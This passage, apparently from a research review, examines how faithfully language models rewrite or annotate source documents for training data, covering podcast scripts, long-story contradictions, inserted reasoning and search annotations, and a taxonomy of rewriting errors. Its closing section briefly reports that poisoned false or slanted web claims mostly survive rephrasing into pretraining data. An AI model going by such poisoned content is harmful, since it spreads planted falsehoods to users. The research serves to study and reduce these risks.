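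An average of 3.89 is hard to turn into an error rate because very different sets of scores can produce it. In one, 89 per cent of turns score 4 (very minor inferences) and 11 per cent score 3 (a mix of supported and unsupported claims). In another, 63 per cent are perfect and 37 per cent score 2 (several significant unsupported claims). These definitions come from the guidelines the team gave human raters, who also had to mark down conversational embellishment with no basis in the document. The scores therefore partly measure invented talk that this report would treat as frame. For example, one turn that the team's system later corrected, in a dialogue based on environmental science coursework, asked why understanding human impacts on the environment is so important. The question strays from the document but contains hardly any factual claim.

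GPT-4o also scored coverage from 1 to 5. Its own scripts averaged 4.81, and those of the three Qwen models averaged 3.5, 3.97 and 4.37 in order of size. Llama's scripts averaged only 2.75, although they were about as faithful as those of the larger Qwen models, since a script can avoid errors by leaving out most of the document.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o both wrote and scored scripts, and a judge may favour its own output. Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated part of the scoring with Qwen2.5-72B, which also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own.

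They also had ten students score 328 turns from 30 of the documents. The students' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the students', ranging from 0.59 for financial documents to 0.68 for policy documents. The best of the older automatic measures, which counts how many of a turn's words appear in the document, had a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for FaithCritic, a model trained to detect unfaithful dialogue, was 0.15.

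A correlation of 0.63 means the judge tends to give higher marks to the turns that people rate higher, with many exceptions. The correlation would be the same if the judge scored every turn one point too low, so the ranking of models and subjects is better supported than the scores themselves.

### Catching and repairing unfaithful turns

The team's remedy, catch-n-repair, checks each turn as soon as the model writes it. If a detector flags the turn, the same model rewrites it using only facts stated in the document, and the script continues from the corrected version. Without this immediate repair, later turns could build on an unsupported remark.

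The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To make examples for it, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to write scripts containing outside knowledge, tangents and plausible but unsupported details. The 70B model then scored the turns. Turns that scored 4 or 5 counted as faithful (17,561 turns) and the others as unfaithful (9,436).

The team tested the detector on 3,039 turns not used in training. Its F1, a score that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, was 79.9 per cent for faithful turns and 67.3 per cent for unfaithful ones. A smaller type of model that can read only 8,192 tokens did worse, at 76.1 and 60.9 per cent, probably because many of the documents are longer than that.

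The detector will probably do worse outside this test, for two reasons. Another model produced its labels, so it learned that model's mistakes too. And most of its bad examples were deliberate additions. A misquoted number such as "more than half" is a different kind of error, and the test has no separate result for it.

The team tested the whole procedure on 20 documents from the five original subjects and 20 from other areas, such as exam evaluations and business practices. GPT-4o's average faithfulness rose from 4.2 to 4.4 on familiar subjects and from 4.0 to 4.4 on unfamiliar ones. Across the five models, the average gain was about 5 per cent on familiar subjects and 10 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With only 20 documents in each group, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but every model improved in both groups. The models still improved when Qwen2.5-72B replaced GPT-4o as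 judge.

Coverage usually fell by 0.2 points or less. GPT-4o's, for example, fell from 4.9 to 4.8 on familiar subjects. Qwen2.5-14B lost more than it gained on those subjects, as faithfulness rose by 0.1 while coverage fell from 3.8 to 3.5. The detector's false alarms may explain some of the loss, because rewriting a sound turn under strict instructions can remove detail that should have stayed.

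### Newer models and a published product

All the models in the podcast study are old by December 2026. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so the study's scores almost certainly understate what current models can do. Later tests of newer models do not measure the same thing.

*PodBench* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 34 models 800 script-writing tasks with up to 21,000 tokens of instructions and source material. Claude Opus 4.5 judged how well each script followed its instructions and how good it was as a podcast. GPT-5.1 scored 95.5 out of 100 for instructions and 69.6 for quality, while GPT-4o scored 89.4 and 56.9. The prompt required scripts to stay grounded in the documents, but the published results don't score faithfulness separately.

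Better scores of this kind don't show greater faithfulness, and the quality marks could even reward less faithful writing. Of the 100 points, 45 are for insight and perspective "rather than mere factual summarization", and another 30 are for features such as opening hooks and pacing. A writer who keeps strictly to a dry report has few ways to earn these points, and even strong models did worst on the 45-point part. Xu and colleagues also found that open models often lost track of roles and turns in scripts for three or four speakers. In a rewritten document, this could attribute one person's opinion to another.

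The Washington Post had trouble with the scripts for a podcast feature that it released in December 2025. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68 and 84 per cent of scripts had failed in three rounds of internal testing. Testers could only pass or fail a script and were told to fail it when in doubt, so the figures don't show how many scripts contained factual errors. However, staff described misattributed and fabricated quotations, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Unlike a line invented for a fictional character, an invented quotation from a real person is a false claim about what that person said. The company's reviewers thought that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much.

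Scripts also tend to drop the source's caveats. *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, an exploratory study, asked doctors who teach and specialists in medical education to rate podcasts made with NotebookLM. The doctors found them useful, while the specialists warned that the content might feel oversimplified. The researchers link this warning to evidence that language models often leave out limitations and qualifiers when they summarise science, as happened in the sleep story.

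### Contradictions inside long stories

A long story can also contradict itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Stories* with ConStory-Bench, 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a minimal plot, while others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

A checking program built on the model o4-mini then searches each story for passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs and records the quotations that show a contradiction. Li and colleagues sort the contradictions into 19 types under five headings: time and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and style. In one example, a hospital receptionist reads the name Michael Johnson in a patient's file and then Robert Wilson on his identity card.

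GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did best, with 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one for every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, GPT-4o had 0.711, and the two weakest systems had more than 3. The most common contradictions were wrong details and muddled timelines. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length, and most models made more when given only a minimal plot. A detailed source document may therefore help a model stay consistent, although none of the prompts asked for a story that reported real facts.

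The contradictions often came long after the original statements. The original statements typically appeared 15 to 30 per cent of the way through a story, and the contradictions clustered between 40 and 60 per cent. For places and dates, the average distance was about 30 per cent of the story's length, or some 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. A checker that examines a few paragraphs at a time would therefore miss many of these conflicts.

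These counts are probably too low. Li and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories in which a model had planted 1,000 contradictions. It found 55 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the passages it flagged were planted errors. Two professional novelists who read the same stories had an F1 of 0.281, against the checker's 0.678. If the checker performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true number of contradictions is about 1.6 times the reported one (0.884 divided by 0.55). The checker also counts deliberate contradictions, such as those behind a surprise ending, as errors.

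A story can be unfaithful to its source without contradicting itself. The short version of the sleep story above is consistent but still has four errors. If a long version had 120 patients in one chapter and 102 in another, it would contradict itself, and at least one figure would also contradict the source. Self-contradiction is the smaller risk for training data made from short passages, because a story of a few hundred words has little room for it.

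### Stories written from a guiding document

Stories can also be based on a document about conduct. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, made stories from Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They wanted a corpus that would teach small language models to behave that way. The training text had to show the principles being applied without quoting the document.

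Claude Opus 5 did nearly all the writing and checking. It extracted principles from each section of the constitution, then invented situations that tested each principle. It drafted stories in which an unnamed AI character shows the qualities the constitution describes, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and it narrated the character's inner experience. A new instance of the model, given the full 34,000-token constitution but not the drafting history, then rewrote each story.

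In the last step, the model scored each story from 0 to 10 for consistency with the constitution and for quality. It also flagged named AI products, unfinished placeholder text and factual claims about the real world. The researchers kept stories that scored at least 8 on both scales and had no flags. They chose these limits after reading a pilot sample themselves. This left 16,321 of the 18,000 drafts, or about 40 million tokens. Another 5 million tokens were conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant for advice.

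Removing every story that makes a factual claim solves the problem of mixing facts with fiction, but only because the constitution is mainly about how to behave. The sleep story would no longer teach anything about sleep without its factual claims.

Lowet and Kurzeja also needed to know whether any effect came from the constitution or just from training on model-written stories. They made a second corpus from a control document, a handbook on careful work that Claude Fable 5.1 had written to match the constitution's structure and tone. The handbook doesn't discuss ethics or mention AI, and its sections have titles such as "Mistakes and spoiled work". The 16,294 control stories, about 41 million tokens in total, follow a process of work and exclude moral dilemmas. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one small module on each corpus and subtracted the control module from the constitution module, which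 could cancel much of what the two had in common, such as tone and format.

Matching the corpora took extra work, because a model that writes thousands of documents tends to repeat phrases. In the constitution corpus, a third of the instructions that introduce the advice conversations began with the label "Deployment context:". The researchers cut this and similar phrases to below 1 per cent of documents. They also found five stock phrases that were much more common in the control corpus and reduced them to their rate in the constitution corpus.

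The method's main weakness is that the same model, Opus 5, wrote, rewrote and scored the stories. If it misreads a principle, it can write the mistake into a story and then score that story highly for consistency. Human review of samples reduces this risk but can't cover all 16,000 stories. These errors are easy to miss because they may lie in a character's motive or tone rather than in a sentence that a checker could compare with the source.

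It also matters more than an invented name, because these stories are meant to teach the model through the character's behaviour. Lowet and Kurzeja cite evidence that documents in which AI systems behave well improve a model's behaviour, even when developers add them during pretraining. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants can absorb traits from human characters who resemble them.

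## Adding annotations while leaving the source text unchanged

Because annotation leaves the source's words unchanged, only the added text can contain new errors. Developers have used annotation to add descriptive tags to passages, insert reasoning between sentences, insert search queries with their results, and mark facts that a model should look up instead of memorising.

### The exact-copy condition

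An annotated text meets the exact-copy condition if deleting the annotations leaves the source document, character for character. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, write it as a formula. If c is a piece of the source, its annotated version is

[x₁, τ₁, x₂, τ₂, …, x_K, τ_K], where concat(x₁, …, x_K) = c

Each x is a stretch of the original, each τ is an inserted thought, and concat joins the stretches in order.

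A short program can test whether the source text is unchanged. Every annotation needs an opening and a closing marker that never occur in the corpus. The program deletes each marked stretch together with its markers, compares what remains with the stored source, and accepts the text only if the two are identical. Spaces and line breaks that come with an annotation must be inside the markers, or a harmless extra space will make the test fail. The comparison takes almost no compute and doesn't need a judge model, unlike most of the checks in a later section.

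Here is the sleep passage with two annotations, using square brackets as markers:

> In 2014 a hospital in Leeds gave a new sleep drug to 120 adults. After six weeks 54 of them slept longer, against 42 of 118 on a placebo. [Note: That is 45 per cent of the drug group and 36 per cent of the placebo group.] Two stopped because of headaches. [Note: Side effects had made it hard to recruit patients.] The researchers said the trial was too small to show whether the drug works.

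Deleting the notes restores the original passage, so the text passes the test. The first note follows from the source by simple arithmetic, but the second is unsupported because the passage contains nothing about recruitment.

Coverage is 100 per cent, as it is for any text that meets the condition. If the first note counts as two statements and the second as one, the source supports 10 of the 11 statements in the whole text, a faithfulness score of 91 per cent. That score overstates the annotator's accuracy, since eight of the ten supported statements are the source's own. The source supports only two of the three statements in the notes, which is a better measure of the annotator's work.

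### Copying out the text or only choosing positions

A model can annotate a passage by writing it out again with notes inserted. Tan and colleagues do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which returns the text with thoughts added. The model is supposed to copy every word of the source, but it may correct a typo, drop a line or turn "54 of them" into "54 patients". A developer who uses this design should check that every output matches the source exactly once the thoughts are removed, and discard any that don't. This check probably removes a larger share of pages with odd spelling or layout, because a model is more likely to tidy them.

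Tan and colleagues wanted to teach reasoning before the usual fine-tuning. They continued training Meta's Llama-3-8B on 10.5 billion tokens of web and mathematical text, either plain or annotated with inserted thoughts, and averaged its accuracy on five tests of mathematics and science. The average was 4.8 per cent before this training, 10.0 per cent after the plain text and 22.2 per cent after the annotated text. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output, raised the 22.2 per cent average to 33.9 per cent. The annotated text kept its advantage after later training on mathematics problems, with averages of 16.5 per cent for plain text and 34.8 per cent for annotated text.

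The result was different for Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model that already solved 90.7 per cent of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Its score fell to 82.2 per cent after training on plain text and to 63.9 per cent after training on annotated text, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 89.1 per cent. The inserted thoughts probably help most when a model has seen little worked reasoning before.

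A model can instead predict only where the markers belong, and a program then inserts them into the stored text. Bad predictions can misplace markers but can't change the source's words. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this design partly because a model that writes out the whole annotated text can "drift away from the source", especially in long documents. The design also takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate the source again. Some rewriters are restricted in a similar way and write a small editing program instead of a new text.

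Feldman and colleagues want a model to look up facts, so they mark the facts in its training text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated a small set of documents, which the team used to train two smaller models. The first labels each token as the beginning of a fact, the inside of one, or neither. For each marked fact, the second writes a question that the fact answers, and an answer in different words. In the sleep passage, the first model might mark "120 adults", and the second might write "How many adults received the new sleep drug in the 2014 Leeds trial?"

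Training then skips the loss on the marked words, so the model gets no practice memorising them. It learns to produce an opening marker where a fact belongs. A second training objective makes the model's internal state at that marker resemble its state after reading the matching question. After training, when the model produces a marker, a program searches a database of marked facts and pastes the best match into the text.

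A 360-million-parameter model trained this way on 90 billion tokens answered 36.9 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, and 21.7 per cent of those in SimpleQA. An ordinary model with the same design and training text scored 18.6 and 1.3 per cent. The two models scored about the same on language understanding, at 55.1 and 55.0 per cent. Access to a database explains much of the gain, since the ordinary model reached 42.5 and 15.3 per cent when given Wikipedia passages with each question. With its database switched off, the new model scored 9.2 and 0.5 per cent, which suggests that it memorised fewer facts than the ordinary one.

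Feldman and colleagues also checked the annotations, which few such studies do. Claude Opus 5 examined 790 of them from 25 Wikipedia articles and found 76.1 per cent correct in every respect. Nearly a third of the 189 faulty ones marked something that wasn't a fact. Some questions gave away information from later in the article, such as one that asked what post an academic held "before becoming a reader" when the text hadn't yet mentioned that promotion. Only about nine of the 790 had an answer that misstated the fact. Most mistakes in this design therefore make training less efficient but don't add false statements to the corpus.

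### Search queries with retrieved evidence

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, insert web searches into ordinary documents so that a model learns to search during pretraining. For example, between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265", they might insert a query about Dante's birth and text from another web page that answers it.

To create training examples for the annotator, a large model, GLM-5.2, marked up documents from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. It used the whole article to choose where to insert queries, but wrote each query from the preceding text alone, since a model in use has only that text. A smaller model trained on these examples then estimates, for every position in the corpus, the probability that a query should come next, and a program keeps the positions where the estimate is at least 5 per cent. The smaller model writes the queries,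 and a keyword search over 134 million web documents supplies the evidence, normally up to 600 characters. A final filter drops evidence that shares too few words with the original text that follows.

The evidence comes from other pages, so it can contradict the source even when every query is sensible. A filter based on shared words won't catch this reliably, because "born in June 1265" and "born in May 1265" differ by only one word. Ponkshe and colleagues leave the evidence out of the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to reproduce it, but the model still learns to rely on it when predicting the next words. In one test, they edited evidence to support false answers, such as 1889 instead of 1879 for Einstein's year of birth. The models trained with searches followed the false evidence more often than ordinary models did. This reliance helps when facts have changed since training but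 does harm when the retrieved page is wrong.

With search available, the models trained this way did better on average over eight question-answering tests than ordinary models that had used the same amount of computation and were given the same queries and results. Fine-tuning on many examples of searching narrowed the gap but didn't fully close it, especially for small models. At 3.3 billion parameters, however, the ordinary model did better after this fine-tuning when both models used the same queries.

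### Descriptive tags

Tags are a simpler kind of annotation because they stand in front of a passage. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) uses them to keep a model's writing varied. Fine-tuning on instructions makes models more helpful but their answers more alike, and the researchers found that this loss of variety grows with model size.

One pipeline splits each document at blank lines, and a Qwen3 model describes each passage with a few tags. For a passage in which a Mrs Sinclair announces that she must leave for the city, the tags include "TOPIC: family relationships", "DOMAIN: literature" and "ACTION: departure". A model pretrained on the tagged text learns to write plausible tags first and then a passage to match. Fine-tuning later skips the loss on the tags, so the model keeps most of the range of subjects it learned in pretraining.

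To measure variety, the team asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a judge model label each one for eight features, such as location and genre. They calculated the entropy of the labels, which is higher when the stories differ more. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tagging method. When the tagged model wrote stories without first producing tags, entropy fell to 7.01. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was almost the same for the two fine-tuned models, at 62.4 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 62.3 per cent with tagging.

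Springer and colleagues accept occasional wrong tags because their method depends on the variety of the tags as a whole. That is reasonable for tags that describe topics and settings, but it would be a poor policy for tags that report findings. For example, putting "OUTCOME: drug effective" in front of the sleep passage would add a claim.

### Inserted reasoning in REER-PT

Most documents leave out some of the steps between one sentence and the next. Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, try to supply these steps where a model would find them most useful. Their pipeline first splits a document into sentences and calculates how surprising each one is to a language model, using perplexity:

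P = exp(−average of log p(token | preceding tokens))

A sentence's perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The pipeline ranks the sentences from highest to lowest perplexity and looks for one place per 1,000 tokens to insert a note.

A sentence can be surprising because it contains a name or date that nobody could have predicted. A second model, the annotation model, therefore checks whether each candidate can be inferred from the text before it, and rejects those that can't. In the sleep passage, nothing before the first sentence could lead a reader to expect "2014" or "Leeds", so a note there would be pointless. The last sentence is a better candidate, because the small groups and the modest difference between them give a reader some reason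 to expect caution.

For each chosen place, the annotation model then drafts several notes, typically of 500 to 1,000 words each. The notes are in the third person, like notes in the margin of a book, and should explain why the next part follows without restating it. The model discards drafts that are the wrong length or reveal the text that follows.

The pipeline then searches for better wording for the surviving drafts. The annotation model rewrites one part of a draft at a time, and the first model measures the perplexity of the original text between the draft and the next insertion point. The pipeline keeps the version with the lowest perplexity. The current version is always a candidate, so perplexity can't rise from one step to the next. At the end, the pipeline inserts the best note between markers, or no note if the text is just as predictable without one.

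Perplexity on the chosen stretches of original text fell from 24.8 without notes to 21.9 with the first-draft notes and 20.5 with the refined notes. Over all the original text, it fell from 18.7 to 17.7. The notes increased the corpus from 23 to 42 billion tokens, so they make up about 45 per cent of the annotated version, although the researchers call the method sparse.

Que and colleagues then trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on the plain corpus and one on the annotated version. Each also trained on the same 500 billion tokens of general text. These are some of the results:

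| Test | Plain (%) | Annotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 52.99 | 55.06 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 25.81 | 27.88 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.20 | 35.70 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 35.95 | 36.85 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 60.37 | 58.54 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 60.85 | 58.20 |

The annotated model gained on all 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning and lost on all three programming tests. The researchers think that notes in the middle of program code break up its structure and lead the model to mix explanation with code. The gains are small and come from one pair of runs, in which the annotated model also trained on 19 billion more tokens. A large effect was unlikely, though, because the annotated corpus was a small part of each model's training text.

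### Denser reasoning in megadocs

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, insert far more reasoning. They cut each web document into equal pieces and have Llama 3.1 8B write a "latent thought" for each cut, explaining how the text after it follows from the text before. A program then inserts the thoughts at the cuts, leaving the document's own words unchanged. Their largest test used 32 thoughts per document. An average document has 1,243 tokens and an average thought 424, so the pieces of source text are about 38 tokens long, the thoughts total some 13,600 tokens, and the source text makes up less than a tenth of the result.

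The team trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, an amount small enough for scarcity to matter, and measured loss on new web text. They expressed each improvement as the amount of extra original text that would have had the same effect. This estimate uses a formula from earlier experiments, where D is the amount of original text:

loss = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

The loss was 3.55 with the originals alone and 3.41 with 32 rephrasings of each document. The formula gives a ratio of ((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23), or about 1.47, which matches the published 1.48 apart from rounding. Latent thoughts gave a ratio of 1.80, equivalent to having 80 per cent more web text. They also raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for rephrasing.

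Some of this gain may come from the knowledge of Llama, which is much larger than the models it helped to train. Llama was prompted for "any missing background knowledge", so the thoughts are meant to contain added claims. Kim and colleagues consider this a greater concern for thoughts than for rephrasing. But they point out that the improvement was larger when they trained a model five times the size, whereas they would expect it to be smaller if the method merely made up for a weak model.

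### Reasoning written with the next sentence in view

In all three reasoning methods, the model that writes the notes is also given the text that follows, so it writes reasoning to fit a known conclusion. The author may have reasoned differently, or simply reported a fact. In the second note in the sleep passage, for example, a model given both the headaches and the sentence about the trial's size can easily connect them through poor recruitment. The result reads like an explanation, although nobody involved in the trial gave it.

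The checks in REER-PT aren't designed to catch this error. The first tests whether the next sentence can be inferred, not whether the note infers it correctly. The second removes notes that give away the next sentence, which the recruitment note doesn't do. Perplexity measures only how predictable the next sentence becomes. "The trial was too small" is less surprising after a note about difficult recruitment, so the false note could score better than a true one. Que and colleagues don't report any check on whether their notes are true.

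Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a more capable model either. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with evidence instead of reasoning. In one version of their Wikipedia corpus, a model wrote the evidence from the training document itself, so that it always contained the fact that came next. They compared the result with ordinary search results and with no annotation, using models of 360 million parameters:

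| Inserted evidence | Perplexity with evidence | Perplexity without evidence | Question answering (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.01 | 7.57 | 3.2 | 35.1 |
| Search results | 7.44 | 7.96 | 12.2 | 33.7 |
| Written from the document | 5.03 | 10.17 | 9.7 | 31.8 |

The question-answering scores are for models with search, except in the first row. Evidence written from the document made the text after it far more predictable, but the model trained on it did worse at answering questions from real search results and on general tests. It had learned to depend on evidence more exact than any it would get in practice. Reasoning written in hindsight might have a similar effect, but no one has run the equivalent test.

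One remedy is to have the annotator write from the preceding text alone, as Ponkshe and colleagues do for queries. Tan and colleagues do something similar in their reinforcement learning stage. The large model only chooses where a thought should go, and the model being trained writes the thought and a continuation without seeing the original continuation. A judge model then gives a reward if the two continuations match closely enough. This prevents the thought from being based on the original continuation, though faulty reasoning can still lead to the right one.

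## The kinds of error and how often they occur

A model that annotates a text can make errors only in its notes, but a model that rewrites the text can introduce an error in any sentence, even in a single rewrite with simple instructions. The categories of added, contradicted and omitted claims describe the result of an error, but a developer who wants to prevent errors also needs to know their causes. For example, a model may get a number wrong because it relied on its memory or because it confused two numbers in the source, and these causes need different remedies.

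The table sorts errors by cause. Each example is a line that a rewriter might produce from the sleep passage.

| Cause | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter fills a gap from memory | "In 2014 a hospital in Leeds gave suvorexant, a new sleep drug, to 120 adults." | Added claim |
| It alters or mixes up names and numbers | "After six weeks 54 of 118 slept longer on the drug, against 42 of 120 on a placebo." | Contradicted claims |
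| It changes how certain a statement is | "The trial showed that the drug does not work." | Contradicted claim |
| It shortens the text | "In 2014 a hospital in Leeds gave a new sleep drug to 120 adults, and after six weeks 54 of them slept longer." | Omitted claims |
| It repeats a false statement in better prose | "Clinicians recorded longer sleep in 54 of 120 patients", where the source had mistyped 45 as 54 | Faithful but false |
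| It flattens the style | "The hospital administered a novel sleep medication to 120 adult participants." | Claims intact, voice lost |

Suvorexant is a natural guess for a rewriter because it is a real sleep drug, which American regulators approved in 2014. Swapping the two group sizes widens the drug's apparent advantage from 9.4 to 10.8 percentage points. The shortened line scores 100 per cent for faithfulness but covers only five of the eight claims (62.5 per cent), and the three it omits all bear on whether the drug is worth taking.

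### Claims from the rewriter's memory

In the appendix to *RePro*, Yu and Xiong put one short web page through eight rewriting set-ups and show the results side by side. The page lists five facts about Gallipoli, the peninsula in Turkey that Allied troops attacked in 1915: its location, the attack, the campaign's other name, the deaths by country, and the withdrawal together with the commemoration on ANZAC Day.

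ReWire, the guided method of Nguyen and colleagues, produced the longest rewrite, using a 70-billion-parameter rewriter. It added the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the Ottoman commander Mustafa Kemal, several named battles and Winston Churchill's resignation. It also dated the start of the campaign to 19 February 1915, the day the naval bombardment began. A 4-billion-parameter rewriter, trained to raise quality scores without any reward for faithfulness, gave 19 May as the start, more than three weeks after the troops had landed. The rewriters added both dates in the same confident style, and only outside knowledge can show which one is right.

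Additions also appear in the output of rewriters trained to be faithful. Yu and Xiong describe their rewriter's Gallipoli text as strictly following the original, but it adds the phrase "Despite initial advances", although the source mentions no advances. In another of their samples, the fashion model Kate Upton "represents" *Elle* in September 2013 in the source and is on its cover in the rewrite. Additions this small are easy to overlook because they read like ordinary connecting phrases.

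The best evidence for an error rate comes from SynPro, the later system in which Yu and Xiong turn documents into questions and answers. They tested it on 1,000 documents that they had not used to train the rewriter, and a judge model classified each output as faithful, as having an incorrect or unsupported answer, or as asking a question off the source's topic.

| Rewriter (1 billion parameters) | Faithful outputs (%) |
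|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8 |
| Trained without a reward for faithfulness | 55.0 |
| Trained with all rewards | 96.1 |

The untrained rewriter gave unfaithful answers 57.0 per cent of the time, which leaves about 8 per cent for off-topic questions. The unfaithful answers include both facts from memory and misreadings of the page, in unknown proportions. The rewriter was also a very small model. Larger ones probably misread less, but they also have more outside knowledge to add.

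The 96.1 per cent for the fully trained rewriter is probably too high. The judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was wrong on 5 per cent of validation examples, which is more than the 3.9 per cent error rate it measured for the rewriter. Its verdicts also served as the reward during training, so the rewriter was trained to satisfy this particular judge.

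Yu and Xiong therefore ran a separate check on names, using a program that finds people, places and organisations. More than 80 per cent of the names matched the source in 76 per cent of the trained rewriter's outputs and 62 per cent of the untrained one's. Training still helped, but the gap was 14 points instead of 61. The two checks measure different things, since an answer can be wrong and still use only names from the page. The real improvement may be anywhere between 14 and 61 points.

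### Altered names and numbers

Rewriters make some errors by wrongly combining words from the source, and medical reports are prone to this. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blocked artery after a stroke. Hallucination rates were 23 to 25 per cent across four models. Naming the wrong side of the body made up 44.74 per cent of the errors, and naming the wrong reopened vessel made up another 30.70 per cent.

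The researchers attribute this to the wording of the reports, which repeat "left", "right" and the names of vessels many times and use short, similar labels for segments, such as M1, A1 and P2, that a model can easily combine wrongly. The models also made other kinds of error. One summary described a successful intervention as unsuccessful, and another mentioned arteries that appeared nowhere in the findings.

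The sleep passage has the same weakness on a smaller scale, with two groups, two group sizes and two results. Both 54 and 118 appear in the passage, so a program that only looked for each number in the source would accept "54 of 118." SynPro's check on names would likewise accept a summary that named the wrong artery, if the source mentioned that artery anywhere.

A rewriter can also copy a number correctly but change what it counts. The Gallipoli page gives *deaths*, such as 43,000 British and 15,000 French. Yu and Xiong's trained rewriter and the same model with plain prompting both called these "casualties", a term that normally includes the wounded. All five figures match the page, but a reader would conclude that far fewer soldiers died. WRAP and ReWire added more outside material to this page but kept the deaths as deaths. A rewriter can thus make fewer errors of one kind but more of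 another, and a single faithfulness score doesn't show this difference.

### Lost caution and changed certainty

Expressions of doubt are often short and informal, and a model told to tidy a page can remove them as clutter. One of Yu and Xiong's samples comes from a website of job interview questions. The question is what the hexadecimal number 0xFF becomes when shifted two places to the right, and the answer begins "i THINK". The rewrite drops these words and sets out the calculation as a worked solution. The answer, 0x3F, is right, so the edit misleads nobody here, but it would have made a wrong answer sound confident too.

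A quality classifier placed the original page at the 5th percentile of the corpus and the rewrite at the 98th. Most of that rise probably came from clearer steps and the removal of website leftovers, but the rewrite also dropped the original's expressions of doubt, and its score still rose. A filter that selects rewritten pages by such scores won't catch this loss.

Rewriters also add doubt and explanations. In one version of the Gallipoli page, the rewriter inserted "approximately" before the death figures, which the source gives without qualification. In another, the Allies withdrew "due to the heavy casualties and strategic challenges". That explanation is plausible, but the source gives no reason for the withdrawal.

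Few rates are available for this kind of error, and counting key points doesn't always catch a change in how strongly a claim is stated. "The drug may help" and "the drug helps" share almost every word, and a lenient judge could accept one as support for the other.

### Omission through shortening

Models tend to summarise unless they are made to keep the original length. Yu and Xiong compared text lengths in a sample of 30,000 documents. When they used prompting alone, their base model, Qwen3-4B, produced shorter, summary-like text, even though the prompt told it to preserve all relevant content, including factual details, reasoning and examples.

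In a key-point check, which measures coverage, the trained rewriter's text supported 95 per cent of the points in the source, so at most 5 per cent were missing. The rewriter made up to 92 per cent fewer omissions than WRAP and ReWire.

That ratio limits how high the omission rate of the worse of the two methods can be. If the trained rewriter omitted 2 per cent of key points, the worse method omitted 2/0.08, or 25 per cent. If all of the missing 5 per cent were omissions, the worse method's rate would be at its limit of 5/0.08, or 62.5 per cent.

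The most extreme omission in the Gallipoli set came from a rewriter trained to score highly on a different quality classifier, one that rates short word sequences. Its text refers to "a detailed account of the casualties" but gives no figures, although the page includes death tolls. It describes the page instead of restating it, in an academic tone that the classifier rated highly.

Rewriters are supposed to delete menus, advertisements and "Sign In" links, so not every omission is a mistake. In a sample of 100 documents, Yu and Xiong found that removal was their rewriter's second most common operation, after paraphrasing. But clutter can be hard to tell from content. One of their samples is the abstract of a philosophy paper surrounded by website buttons. The rewrite deletes the buttons and also the paper's DOI, the permanent identifier that a reader would need to find it.

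Medical researchers have assessed the harm of errors as well as their type, which studies of rewritten training text rarely do. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits. Reviewers marked inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions of clinically relevant information. Different types of error tended to appear in different parts of the summary, and the average error had a low potential for harm. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had experts mark invented and missing statements in medical summaries, and assessed the harm of an error separately from its type.

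### False statements in better prose

A faithful rewrite also preserves the source's mistakes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that false or slanted claims in web text survived WRAP-style rephrasing in 65.3 per cent of 300 documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

More faithful rewriting would raise this rate. Rewriters also drop true claims when they shorten a page, so a missing claim wasn't necessarily dropped because it was false.

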